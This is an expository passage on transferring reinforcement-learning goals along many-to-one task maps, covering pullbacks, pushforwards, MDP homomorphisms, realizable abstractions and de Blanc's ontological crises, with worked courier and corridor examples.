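# Pulling goals back and pushing them forward along many-to-one task maps

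## Fine settings, coarse settings and the map between them

Goal transfer is the problem of turning a measure of success for one task into the matching measure for another. It comes up mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act from numerical rewards. Good rewards are laborious to write, so researchers would rather reuse one than start again. To do so, they need a link between the two tasks, usually a map that matches every situation in one with a situation in the other. Such maps often send several situations to the same one. For example, a map from a building to its floor plan sends the kitchen in the dark, the kitchen with a wet floor and the kitchen with somebody in the doorway to the same rectangle.

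Because several situations in the building can map to the same rectangle on the plan, transferring a goal works differently in each direction. A single formula transfers a goal from the plan to the building. To transfer one from the building to the plan, someone must first decide what number to give a rectangle when the situations that map to it have different numbers.

Two transfer methods from 2026 work in the easy direction, where the map runs from the task that lacks a goal to the task that has one. In *ASPECT*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) want an agent that has learned to pick up a blue box to pick up a yellow toy duck with no further training. They split each state into its layout u and the identity v of the object in it, and use a map Φ to swap the new identity for an old one proposed by a language model. The reward for an action a in the new task is then R_T((u, v),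 a) = R_S((u, Φ(v)), a), which is the old task's reward for that action in the matching old state. In *Learning to Undo*, Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026) study an agent that knows its old task completely and gets no reward signal while it adapts to the new one. The agent learns an "undo map" from new sensor readings to old ones, then runs its old behaviour on the mapped readings.

### Settings, goals and task maps

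A *setting* is the set of situations over which someone describes a task, along with the actions and dynamics when those matter. The standard form for a setting with dynamics is the Markov decision process. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

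A *goal* on a setting X is a function R that assigns a number R(x) to every situation x in X. The reward of a Markov decision process is a goal in this sense if each state-action pair counts as a situation.

A *task map* is a function f from a setting X to a setting Y. X is the *fine* setting and Y the *coarse* one when f merges situations of X that Y does not tell apart. The *fibre* of a coarse situation y is everything that f sends to it:

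f⁻¹(y) = {x in X : f(x) = y}

Abel's example is a corridor N cells wide and M cells long with the exit at the far end. Sideways position doesn't matter for getting out, so a map that keeps only the distance along the corridor reduces N × M situations to M, and each fibre is a row of N cells. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the map in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) groups each state-action pair with its mirror image. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) maps whole histories of interaction to states, so each fibre is a set of histories that the agent cannot tell apart.

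To *pull back* a goal S from Y to X is to score each fine situation by the coarse situation it lands on:

(pullback of S)(x) = S(f(x))

To *push forward* a goal R from X to Y is to combine, for each coarse situation, the values that R takes on its fibre:

(pushforward of R)(y) = A(R(x) for all x in f⁻¹(y))

The first formula uses only S and f. The second also uses an *aggregation rule* A, such as a maximum, a minimum, a weighted average or a vote, and it assumes that every fibre is nonempty. Reinforcement learning definitions of such maps usually ensure this by requiring f to map onto all of Y, as *MDP Homomorphic Networks* does.

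Policies can also be pulled back. If π is a policy on abstract states and φ is the map, in Abel's notation, then π(φ(s)) is a policy on the original states, and an agent can follow it without having planned in the larger setting.

### A courier with three places to leave a parcel

A courier robot can leave a parcel at the door, with a neighbour or at the depot. The parcel's value can depend on two independent facts about the day. The weather is dry with probability 0.55 and otherwise rainy, and the neighbour is known with probability 0.5 and otherwise a stranger, which makes four contexts. A parcel left at the door is worth 10 in dry weather and −6 in rain. A parcel left with the neighbour is worth 7 if the neighbour is known and −1 if the neighbour is a stranger. A parcel left at the depot is always worth 1.

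| Place | Dry, known neighbour (0.275) | Dry, stranger (0.275) | Rain, known neighbour (0.225) | Rain, stranger (0.225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| Neighbour | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Depot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fine setting X has 12 situations, one for each cell. The coarse setting Y has only the three places. The task map f keeps the place and drops the context, so each fibre is a row of the table. The column heads show the probabilities of the contexts. A cell has no probability until the robot has a policy.

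Suppose first that the firm has a goal on the coarse setting that scores door 3, neighbour 2 and depot 0. Pulling it back takes twelve lookups and doesn't require consulting anyone. The door in the rain next to a stranger maps to "door" and scores 3, as does the door in every other context. The neighbour row becomes four 2s and the depot row four 0s.

Suppose the firm has the fine goal in the table and wants one number for "door". The values in its fibre are 10, 10, −6 and −6. The firm could choose the highest value, the lowest, or a figure in between based on a weather forecast, but each choice uses a rule that is not part of f. The depot needs no such rule because its four values are equal. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) states the general condition for Markov decision processes: one may read the abstract reward off any member of a merged group if all members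 have the same immediate reward and the same transitions between groups. A fine goal that is constant on every fibre *factors through* the map, which means that it is the pullback of some coarse goal. The courier's fine goal is constant on the depot fibre but not on the door and neighbour fibres, so it does not factor through f.

### Distributions go forward, functions go back

The courier's difficulty arises because a goal is a function on situations, and pushing a function forward along a many-to-one map can require choices. The operation mathematicians call "pushforward" requires none, but it applies to probability distributions and other measures, which assign an amount to each set of situations.

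Take a robot that leaves the parcel at the door when it is dry, goes to a known neighbour when it rains, and otherwise drives to the depot. Its policy puts probability 0.275 on each of the two dry door cells, 0.225 on the neighbour cell for rain and a known neighbour, 0.225 on the depot cell for rain and a stranger, and 0 on the rest. To find how often the parcel ends up at each place, add along the rows: door 0.55, neighbour 0.225, depot 0.225. In general, a distribution p on X gives the distribution

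(f₊p)(y) = sum of p(x) over all x in f⁻¹(y)

and no other answer would be correct, because the parcel is at the door exactly when it is in one of the four door situations. The recipe does not even depend on ordinary real-valued weights. *Non-archimedean integration on totally disconnected spaces* (2025) has the same instruction for a much stranger number system: give each fibre the total weight of its points.

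Oda (2026), in *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry*, sets out the two movements side by side for physics experiments, where X holds the physical outcomes of a collision and Y what the detector records. The measure over outcomes goes forward to the record, and a numerical quantity defined on the record goes back to the outcomes by composition. One identity ties them together:

sum over y of S(y)·(f₊p)(y) = sum over x of S(f(x))·p(x)

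For the courier with the coarse goal 3, 2, 0, the left side is 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.225 + 0 × 0.225 = 2.1. The right side, summed over the fine cells, is 0.825 + 0.825 + 0.45 + 0 = 2.1. Pushing the distribution forward and pulling the goal back give the same expected score. The identity does not help convert a fine goal into a coarse one.

If we add the rewards in each row, as we add probabilities, the ranking can depend on how finely the columns are divided. The sums are 8 for the door, 12 for the neighbour and 4 for the depot, so the neighbour comes first. Now suppose that the firm starts to record whether a dry day is windy, a detail with no effect on any parcel. Each dry column splits in two, and the totals become 28 for the door (four 10s and two −6s), 18 for the neighbour and 6 for the depot. The door now comes first, although only the record-keeping has changed. Splitting a cell doesn't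 change a row's total probability, because the cell's probability is divided between the parts, but both halves of a cell with a reward of 10 are still worth 10.

Physics distinguishes extensive quantities, such as mass, from intensive ones, such as temperature. Half a block has half the mass of the whole block but the same temperature. Probability is like mass in this respect, and reward is like temperature. William Lawvere's *Categories of Space and Quantity* (1992) uses this division of variable quantities as a starting point for a general theory.

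The two are easy to confuse, even with the definitions on the page. Abel's formula for the reward of a merged state correctly weights the starting states within the fibre, but it also sums the rewards over all the merged next states without weights. A reward of 1 on every step would come out as 5 if the next fibre had five members. For the transition probabilities, the same unweighted sum over next states is right. The problem disappears when the reward doesn't depend on the next state, a shorthand that Abel occasionally uses. The opposite mistake is to copy probabilities backwards as if they were rewards. Palattuparambil and colleagues require the probability of reaching a new state s′ to equal the old probability of reaching h(s′), where h is their map from new states to old. If h merges two new states, and the agent is certain to reach the old state they share, both new states get probability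 1, for a total of 2. Their condition therefore suits a one-for-one relabelling of objects. A map that merges states needs only the weaker condition that the probabilities within a fibre add up to the old one. Their reward condition works for both kinds of map.

A distribution can still help to push a function forward, by supplying weights for an average. In an appendix to *Basics of the b-calculus*, a text on differential operators, Daniel Grieser explains that the natural candidate for the pushforward of a function is its integral over each fibre, which depends on the measure chosen for the fibre. Reinforcement learning has several names for these weights. Abel's abstract reward needs a "weighting function" whose values sum to 1 within each merged state. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives every abstract state an "encoding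 distribution" over the original states. Majeed uses a "dispersion distribution" over histories and leaves it arbitrary.

Majeed allows that generality because no history ever happens twice, so histories have no long-run visit frequencies of the usual kind to use as weights. Even where such frequencies exist, they can depend on how the agent behaves. The robot described above uses the door only in dry weather, so the door's average value in its records would be 10. A robot that left every parcel at the door would record a much lower average from the same table and the same map.

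### When the map merges nothing

If f is one-to-one and reaches all of Y, every fibre has exactly one member, and the push-forward problem goes away. The maximum, minimum and average over a fibre are all the same number, so the coarse value at y can only be R(f⁻¹(y)). Pulling the result back returns R. *Mathematics for theoretical physics* (2012) states that push forward and pull back of measures are likewise inverse operations when the map is a homeomorphism, meaning one-to-one, onto and continuous both ways. "Fine" and "coarse" also lose their meaning when f is one-to-one and onto, since neither setting has a distinction that the other lacks.

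Some of the cases that Mahajan and colleagues consider are close to this ideal. A change in the frame of reference turns one set of coordinates into another and can be reversed without loss. Sensor fusion, in which the agent must reduce many readings to a few, generally loses information, and there the undo map can send many readings to one.

Even a one-to-one map affects distributions and functions differently when situations form a continuum. Grieser's example is the map x ↦ x³ on the real line. Mass spread evenly with density 1 becomes concentrated near zero, with density ⅓·y^(−2/3), while a goal that equals 1 everywhere is unchanged. But moving either one involves no choice, and the asymmetry between pulling back and pushing forward is gone.

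The problem of choosing a coarse score returns as soon as the map merges two situations with different values. Suppose the courier's map keeps the place and the weather and drops only whether the neighbour is a known one. The coarse setting then has six situations, each with two members in its fibre. Both members have value 10 at the door when it is dry, −6 at the door in rain, and 1 at the depot in either weather, so these four situations simply take the shared value as their score. The two neighbour situations each contain a 7 and a −1, so they have no shared value to take.

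## Pulling a goal back: what the map settles

The conflict between the neighbour's 7 and −1 arises only when we push a goal forward from the fine setting to the coarse one. Pulling a goal back creates no such conflict, because each fine situation maps to only one coarse situation and therefore gets only one score.

### Why there is only one candidate

Let f be a task map from X to Y and let S be a goal on Y. We ask one thing of a fine goal R, that each x should score whatever f(x) scores:

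R(x) = S(f(x)) for every x in X

Exactly one goal R satisfies R(x) = S(f(x)) for every x. Such a goal exists because f gives each x exactly one image and S gives that image exactly one number. It is unique because if R′ also satisfies the condition, then R′(x) = S(f(x)) = R(x) for every x, so R′ and R are the same goal. The argument uses no probabilities, actions or weights.

The requirement assumes that everything f discards is irrelevant to the goal. Where that is false, the pulled-back goal is too crude, though it is still the only goal that meets the requirement.

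Coarse situations that f never reaches don't affect the pullback. If the firm's list included a fourth place, a locker that the robot cannot open, two coarse goals that differed only in the locker's score would have the same pullback. When f reaches all of Y, different coarse goals have different pullbacks, and anyone who has R and f can recover S by looking up R at any member of each fibre.

A ranking transfers in the same way. If the firm knows only that it prefers the door to the neighbour and the neighbour to the depot, then x ranks above x′ exactly when f(x) ranks above f(x′), and members of the same fibre tie. This determines a unique ranking of the twelve cells, though many sets of numbers would represent it.

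### Order, sums and repeated maps

*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) writes f\*S for the pullback of S along f. The pullback's main properties follow from evaluating both sides at a single x.

Pulling back preserves order. If S(y) ≤ T(y) for every y, then S(f(x)) ≤ T(f(x)) for every x. Within one goal, if y scores more than y′, everything in the fibre of y scores more than everything in the fibre of y′. Pulling back also preserves sums, since f\*(S + T) and f\*S + f\*T both equal S(f(x)) + T(f(x)) at x. It preserves constants too, so a goal that equals 5 everywhere on Y pulls back to one that equals 5 everywhere on X. Suppose the courier firm adds a fuel charge of −1 for the depot to its coarse scores of 3, 2 and 0. Every depot cell scores −1 whether the firm adds the charge first and pulls back the resulting 3, 2 and −1, or pulls back the scores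 and the charge separately and adds them cell by cell.

Zhang notes that pulling back never increases the largest absolute value of a function. This applies to the difference between two coarse goals, so if the coarse scores are off by at most 0.5, the fine scores are also off by at most 0.5, however many situations the map merges.

Maps often come in stages. Let g send the twelve parcel situations to the six combinations of place and weather, and let h send those six to the three places, so that h(g(x)) = f(x). Pulling S back through h and then through g gives

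(g\*(h\*S))(x) = (h\*S)(g(x)) = S(h(g(x))) = (f\*S)(x)

The first stage gives a score of 3 to both door situations, 2 to both neighbour situations and 0 to both depot situations. The second stage copies each of these six scores to two cells, producing the same table of twelve scores as before. The goal passes through the maps in the reverse order from the situations. A designer with a long chain of simplifications can pull a goal back one stage at a time, or compose the maps and pull it back in a single step.

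### Expected scores agree

The identity relating pulled-back goals to pushed-forward distributions takes three lines to derive when X is finite. Let p be a distribution on X.

sum over x of S(f(x))·p(x)
= sum over y of [ sum over x in f⁻¹(y) of S(f(x))·p(x) ]
= sum over y of S(y)·[ sum over x in f⁻¹(y) of p(x) ]
= sum over y of S(y)·(f₊p)(y)

The first step groups the terms by fibre. Every x lies in exactly one fibre, so each term appears exactly once. The second step factors S(f(x)) out of the inner sum, because it equals S(y) throughout the fibre. The remaining inner sum is the definition of f₊p. A fine goal that varied within the fibre could not be factored out this way.

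The identity gave 2.1 for a robot that checked the weather first. A second robot ignores the weather, leaves the parcel with the neighbour if the neighbour is known, and otherwise leaves it at the door. It puts probability 0.275 on "neighbour, dry, known", 0.225 on "neighbour, rain, known", 0.275 on "door, dry, stranger" and 0.225 on "door, rain, stranger". With the pulled-back scores, the expected total is 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.825 + 0.675 = 2.5. Pushing the distribution forward gives 0.5 for the neighbour, 0.5 for the door and 0 for the depot, and 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 is also 2.5. To evaluate any policy under a pulled-back goal, the firm needs to know only how often parcels end up at each place.

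For a single distribution, other fine goals can give the same expected score as the coarse goal. The firm could score "door, dry, stranger" at 3.9 and "door, rain, stranger" at 1.9, and this robot's expected score would still be 2.5. But only the pullback satisfies the expectation identity for every distribution on X. A distribution that puts all its probability on one situation x has expected fine score R(x) and expected coarse score S(f(x)), so R(x) must equal S(f(x)) for every x.

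In continuous settings, integrals replace the sums, and the identity is called the change-of-variables formula. In *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022) use it to prove that abstraction preserves values in control problems with continuous states and actions.

### From rewards to plans

A robot with the right reward still needs a plan, and how good a plan is depends on where its actions lead. S and f contain no information about this, so a plan can carry over from the coarse setting to the fine one only if the dynamics of the two settings also correspond.

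The standard form of this correspondence is the MDP homomorphism, where MDP is short for Markov decision process. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, define it as a map f from the fine states onto the coarse states, together with a map gₓ for each fine state x that sends the actions available in x onto the actions available in f(x). Write R_X and P_X for the rewards and transition probabilities of the fine process, and R_Y and P_Y for those of the coarse one. The maps must satisfy two conditions for every x, every action a and every coarse state y′:

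R_X(x, a) = R_Y(f(x), gₓ(a))

P_Y(y′ | f(x), gₓ(a)) = sum of P_X(x′ | x, a) over all x′ in f⁻¹(y′)

The reward condition requires the fine reward to be the pullback of the coarse reward along the map that sends the pair (x, a) to (f(x), gₓ(a)). The transition condition requires the coarse distribution over next states to be the pushforward of the fine one. Someone who has only a coarse reward can satisfy the reward condition by defining R_X as the pullback. But the transition condition is a factual claim about two sets of dynamics, so no choice of reward can make it true.

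The action maps let the same behaviour have different names in different places. Ravindran and Barto illustrate this with a square grid that has its goal in one corner and is symmetric about a diagonal. Moving east in one cell brings the agent a step closer to the goal, as does moving north in the mirror-image cell. A homomorphism can merge the two cells if it sends "east" in one and "north" in the other to the same coarse action. If action names had to stay fixed, no homomorphism could make the grid smaller.

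A coarse policy π gives a probability π(b | y) to each coarse action b in each coarse state y. Ravindran and Barto turn it into a *lifted policy* on the fine states by dividing each probability equally among the matching actions:

π↑(a | x) = π(b | f(x)) / (number of actions in x that gₓ sends to b), where b = gₓ(a)

If the coarse policy picks b with probability 0.6 and three fine actions match b, each gets 0.2. Ravindran and Barto point out that only the total of 0.6 matters, and that they split it evenly to make the lifted policy unique. A goal needs no such convention, but a policy does because it assigns each state a distribution over actions. The dependence on states pulls back by composition, as a reward does. Moving the probabilities from coarse actions to fine ones requires a choice, whereas moving them from fine to coarse does not. The choice is harmless here because matching actions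 have the same reward and the same chance of leading to each coarse state.

When there is a continuum of matching actions, there is no finite number to divide by. In *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) call lifting policies "a tricky construction" that relies on finite sets of states and actions. A year earlier, the same group had considered only deterministic policies, for which it is enough to pick one matching action in each state. In the 2023 paper, they prove that lifted policies also exist for randomised policies.

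### Why backing up and pulling back can change places

*Backing up* a value function replaces each state's value with the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Under the homomorphism conditions, pulling a coarse value function back and then backing it up with the fine dynamics gives the same function as backing it up with the coarse dynamics and then pulling it back. Zhang states this as a lemma for the case in which both settings have the same actions and every gₓ leaves them unchanged.

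Let U be any value function on Y. Pulling U back gives each fine state x′ the value U(f(x′)). A backup with the fine dynamics and the lifted policy then gives x the value

sum over a of π(a | f(x)) · [ R_X(x, a) + γ · sum over x′ of P_X(x′ | x, a) · U(f(x′)) ]

Three substitutions turn this into the coarse backup:

1. The reward condition lets us write R_Y(f(x), a) in place of R_X(x, a).
2. The inner sum is the expected value of a pulled-back function. By the expectation identity, it equals the expected value of U after the next-state distribution has gone forward along f.
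3. By the transition condition, that pushed-forward distribution is P_Y(· | f(x), a).

The expression is now

sum over a of π(a | f(x)) · [ R_Y(f(x), a) + γ · sum over y′ of P_Y(y′ | f(x), a) · U(y′) ]

which is the coarse backup of U, looked up at f(x). The second substitution works for any map and any dynamics. Only the other two use the homomorphism conditions.

The result for a single backup extends to the full value of a policy, meaning its expected discounted reward over an unlimited future. That value is the one function that a backup leaves unchanged. There cannot be two such functions, because each backup multiplies the largest gap between two value functions by at most γ, which is less than 1. Now take the coarse value of π and pull it back. By the lemma, a fine backup of this function equals the pullback of a coarse backup, and the coarse backup changes nothing. The pulled-back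 function therefore survives the fine backup unchanged, so it is the fine value of the lifted policy:

V_X(x) = V_Y(f(x)) for every x

The same argument works for the best achievable values, with a maximum over actions in place of the average over π. Ravindran and Barto had already shown that an optimal policy for the coarse process lifts to an optimal policy for the fine process. For finite processes, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues extend the equality of values to every coarse policy and its lift, including when the action maps rename or merge actions.

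Values, like rewards, can be pulled back from coarse states to fine ones using the map alone, but pushing them forward requires extra information. With a deterministic map, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* pulls coarse values back by composing them with the map. To push fine values forward, it gives each group the value of a chosen representative state.

### A merge that keeps the reward and breaks the plan

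Suppose a floor plan shows a single hallway, A, with a door to the street, G. In the building, a locked gate divides the hallway in half. One half, a1, has the door, and the other, a2, has no way out. The map f sends a1 and a2 to A and sends the street to itself. In the coarse model, going forward takes a robot from A to G. In the building, going forward takes it from a1 to G, but from a2 it stays in a2. The robot earns 1 for every step it spends in the street, where it stays once it arrives, and nothing in the hallway. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

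| Fine situation | Reward pulled back from the plan | Value pulled back from the plan | True value of always going forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| a2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The reward column is correct because neither half of the hallway is the street, so both score 0. The value of G is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In the coarse model, A is one step from G, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is correct for a1, but from a2 a robot following the lifted policy pushes against the gate forever and gets no reward.

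The third substitution fails because the next-state distribution from a2 puts all its probability on a2. Its pushforward therefore puts all its probability on A, whereas the coarse model wrongly puts it on G. As a result, the two orders of operation give different values at a2. A coarse backup leaves A at 9, which pulls back to 9 at a2. Pulling back first and then backing up with the true dynamics gives a2 the value 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and further backups give 7.29, 6.561 and so on toward 0. The expectation identity still holds, since a robot stuck in a2 has an expected score of 0 whether the firm computes it in the building or on the plan.

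No other transition probability for A would fix the coarse model, because the probability of reaching G is 1 from a1 and 0 from a2. A probability of one half gives A a value of about 8.2, which is wrong for both states, although error bounds exist for averaged models of this kind. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* calls a partition of the states homogeneous if, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks. The hallway's partition is not homogeneous. The paper gives an algorithm that splits the blocks of any partition just enough to make it homogeneous. Here it would separate a1 from a2 and return the three original states.

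If the gate is unlocked, going forward leads from a2 to a1 and from a1 to G. The transition condition still fails, because the chance of reaching G in one step is still 0 from a2 and 1 from a1, so the algorithm would still split the hallway. But the plan now works from both halves, although a robot that starts in a2 arrives one step later and earns 8.1 instead of 9. The homomorphism conditions therefore rule out this harmless delay as well as the dead end.

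### Comparing whole visits instead of single steps

Some papers relax these conditions. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, for example, requires only a linear relationship between the value functions. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) replaces the conditions with ones that tolerate delay. Its method belongs to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chains together *options*, which are policies that each run for several steps. Here, each option starts when the agent enters a fibre and stops when it leaves, and a single coarse action represents the whole option.

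Two quantities describe an option that starts from a given entry state. Its *in-fibre reward* is the expected discounted reward that the agent collects before leaving. Its *exit weight* towards a neighbouring coarse state y′ (a convenient name here, not the paper's) is the expected value of γ^τ if the agent leaves for y′ after τ steps, counting 0 if it leaves for somewhere else or never leaves. A likely exit and a quick exit both raise the weight. If the coarse model is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same discount factor, the corresponding figures for a coarse action b in state y are

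in-fibre reward = R_Y(y, b) / (1 − γ·P_Y(y | y, b))

exit weight towards y′ = γ·P_Y(y′ | y, b) / (1 − γ·P_Y(y | y, b))

The denominators account for the possibility that the coarse process stays in y for several steps before it moves on.

An abstraction is (α, β)-*realizable* if every coarse action has an option such that, from every entry state, the coarse in-fibre reward exceeds the option's by at most α/(1 − γ) and each coarse exit weight exceeds the option's by at most β/(1 − γ). These bounds limit only how far the option falls short, so it can do better than the coarse model. If α = β = 0, the abstraction is *perfectly realizable*.

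Entry states matter because some states in a fibre can be farther from the exit than others. In one of the paper's grid worlds, with γ = 0.95, the agent needs 11 steps to cross a block from one entrance and 21 from another. The exit weights are about 0.57 and 0.34, so a coarse model with a weight of 0.6 fits the near entrance but is much too high for the far one. Cipollone and colleagues therefore let the coarse transitions depend on the previous coarse state as well as the current one, which an MDP homomorphism does not do. In the hallway with the locked gate, suppose the robot can enter a1 only from the kitchen and a2 only from the cellar. Their kind of coarse model can give "forward" the correct exit weight in both cases, 0.9 after the kitchen and 0 after the cellar.

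If an abstraction is (α, β)-realizable and the agent follows the matching options in place of a coarse policy, then at every entry state it earns at least the coarse value minus

α/(1 − γ)² + β·N / ((1 − γ)²·(1 − γ_Y))

where N is the number of coarse states and γ_Y is the coarse discount factor, which may be smaller than γ. The number of fine states does not appear, and it can be infinite. This guarantee alone does not make the result good, because a coarse model with no rewards and no exits passes the test trivially. Cipollone and colleagues therefore add a second condition. An abstraction is *admissible* if, for every option, some coarse action has at least as high an in-fibre reward and at least as high an exit weight in every direction. The coarse model is then optimistic, and carrying out its best policy comes within the same margin of the best possible fine policy.

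With α = β = 0, the margin is zero and the resulting policy is optimal. For small positive errors, the bound is loose. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.95 no policy can have a discounted return above 20. With three coarse states, γ_Y = 0.95, α = 0 and β = 0.001, the margin is 24, so every policy satisfies the bound. The theorem is most informative when the abstraction is exact or nearly exact.

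Cipollone and colleagues prove that every MDP homomorphism gives an admissible and perfectly realizable abstraction, and that the converse is false. Their counterexample has the same structure as the hallway with the gate unlocked. It has three states in sequence, s0 → s1 → s2, with one action and a reward of 1 per step in s2. The map merges s0 and s1, and the agent enters at s0. No homomorphism can use this map, because s1 always leads directly to s2 and s0 never does. The coarse model in their abstraction leaves the merged state with probability γ/(1 + γ) at each step.

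That probability comes from matching exit weights. The agent always takes two steps to get from s0 to s2, so the exit weight is γ². If the coarse process leaves with probability q at each step, its exit weight is γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)). Setting the two equal gives q = γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.47 when γ = 0.9. The merged state then has coarse value 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which matches the value of s0 but not that of s1, which is 9. The coarse value is therefore correct only at the state where the agent enters, whereas under a homomorphism coarse values pull back correctly to every fine state.

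Carrying out the coarse plan also takes more work than lifting a policy, because each coarse action needs an option. Cipollone and colleagues treat finding each option as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises the reward inside the fibre while keeping each exit weight above a required minimum. Their algorithm, RARL, learns these options from experience and lowers coarse rewards that prove too optimistic, but it cannot correct the map it is given.

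If the fine reward is a pullback, the in-fibre rewards need no separate check in the exact case. Every state in a fibre then has the same reward c, so an agent that leaves after τ steps collects c(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)) = c(1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ). The expected value of this total depends on the option only through the expected value of γ^τ, which is the sum of the exit weights. The same relation holds in the coarse model if it uses the same discount factor, so equal exit weights imply equal in-fibre rewards. For example, if the merged state in the counterexample gave a reward of 1 per step, the agent would collect 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 on its way through s0 and s1, and the coarse formula also gives 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.526) = 1.9.

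## Distinctions the coarse goal never made

A courier robot using the pulled-back scores of 3, 2 and 0 leaves every parcel at the door, because the door always scores 3. Under the firm's detailed table, that robot averages 10 × 0.55 − 6 × 0.45 = 2.8 per parcel. A robot that uses the door only when it is dry, and in rain takes the parcel to a known neighbour or else to the depot, averages 5.5 + 1.575 + 0.225 = 7.3. Under the pulled-back goal the ranking is reversed, with the first robot averaging 3 and the second 2.1.

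The pullback itself is correct, but it doesn't show why wet doors and dry doors tie. S(f(x)) is the same function whether the firm doesn't mind if parcels get wet, or minds very much but stated its goal in terms that couldn't include the weather.

A firm with a detailed table can notice the mistake, but an agent that replaces its model of the world with a finer one has no such table, because its only goal refers to the old model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. An *ontology* is the set of states and objects in a model. In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines what it should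 do.

A goal defined on sensor readings would survive the change, since the agent has the same sensors before and after. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

### Fitting a map from the new model to the old

In de Blanc's method, the new model is the fine setting X and the old one the coarse setting Y. The agent looks for a map φ from X to Y, because it can then pull its old goal back. The map is usually a *stochastic map*, which sends each new state x to a probability distribution over old states. The pulled-back score is an average:

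(pullback of S)(x) = sum over y of φ(y | x)·S(y)

If φ sends each x to a single y with certainty, this is the ordinary S(f(x)).

Both models have finitely many hidden states. For each action, a matrix gives the probabilities of the next state, and another matrix gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on this structure, not on the states' labels. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to this. A one-to-one matching can be reversed, so de Blanc also fits a second stochastic map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.

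The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ, take an action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for that action. The same should hold with the models swapped. Each model should also predict nearly the same sensor readings for a state as the other model does for its translation.

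De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution p and an approximation q is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. When p assigns probability 1 to one outcome, the divergence is −log of the probability q assigns to that outcome. A translation that gives the true outcome probability zero therefore has infinite divergence. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise the total divergence over all states, all actions and both directions.

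### The corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it moves into a wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the fitted map and the scores that two old goals receive in the new corridor. De Blanc considers the first goal, "right end". The second, "third of four cells", is an extra test of the same map.

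| New cell | Old cell it maps to | "Right end" | "Third of four cells" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for "right end" is as expected, partly because of the sensors. If φ sent new cell 4 to the old right end with certainty, the old model would predict a "right end" reading that the agent never gets in cell 4, and the cost would be infinite.

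The sensors do not distinguish the three inner cells, so the fit there depends on movement. If φ sent the middle cell entirely to old cell 2, a move left would lead to old cell 1, which the fitted φ⁻¹ translates as new cell 1 with certainty. But the agent would be in new cell 2, so the cost would again be infinite. Splitting the middle cell between old cells 2 and 3 avoids this but makes the predictions mediocre in both directions. After a move right from the middle, the translated prediction gives the correct cell, 4, a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.360, and gives the right end 0.496. No map could make the two corridors match perfectly, because the old one takes three moves to cross and the new one takes four.

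De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the cells at the ends, but new cell 3 returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and more often comes back as cell 2 or cell 4.

For the goal "third of four cells", the target in the old corridor was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, so the programmers never had to choose between these descriptions. In the new corridor, the first description matches cell 4 and the second matches cell 3. The fitted map gives cell 4 the full score and cell 3 about half.

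These scores affect what the agent does. It can't stand still in an inner cell, so in the old corridor the best it could do was step out of the third cell in either direction and back in again, for an average score of 0.5 per step. In the new corridor, going back and forth between cells 4 and 3 averages (1 + 0.496)/2 = 0.748, while going back and forth between cells 4 and 5 averages 0.5. The agent now does better by stepping left, entirely because of the weight of 0.496.

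That weight is chosen to make two sets of predictions agree as closely as possible. It is not the chance of being in old cell 3, since there is no old cell 3. The fit is also not always unique. De Blanc used a hill-climbing search, which makes small changes as long as they lower the total mismatch between the predictions. The search ended at several local optima, and the table shows the best map from ten runs. Two maps that fit almost equally well can give different pulled-back goals.

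### What changes when the map is stochastic

Expected scores still agree. For any distribution p on X,

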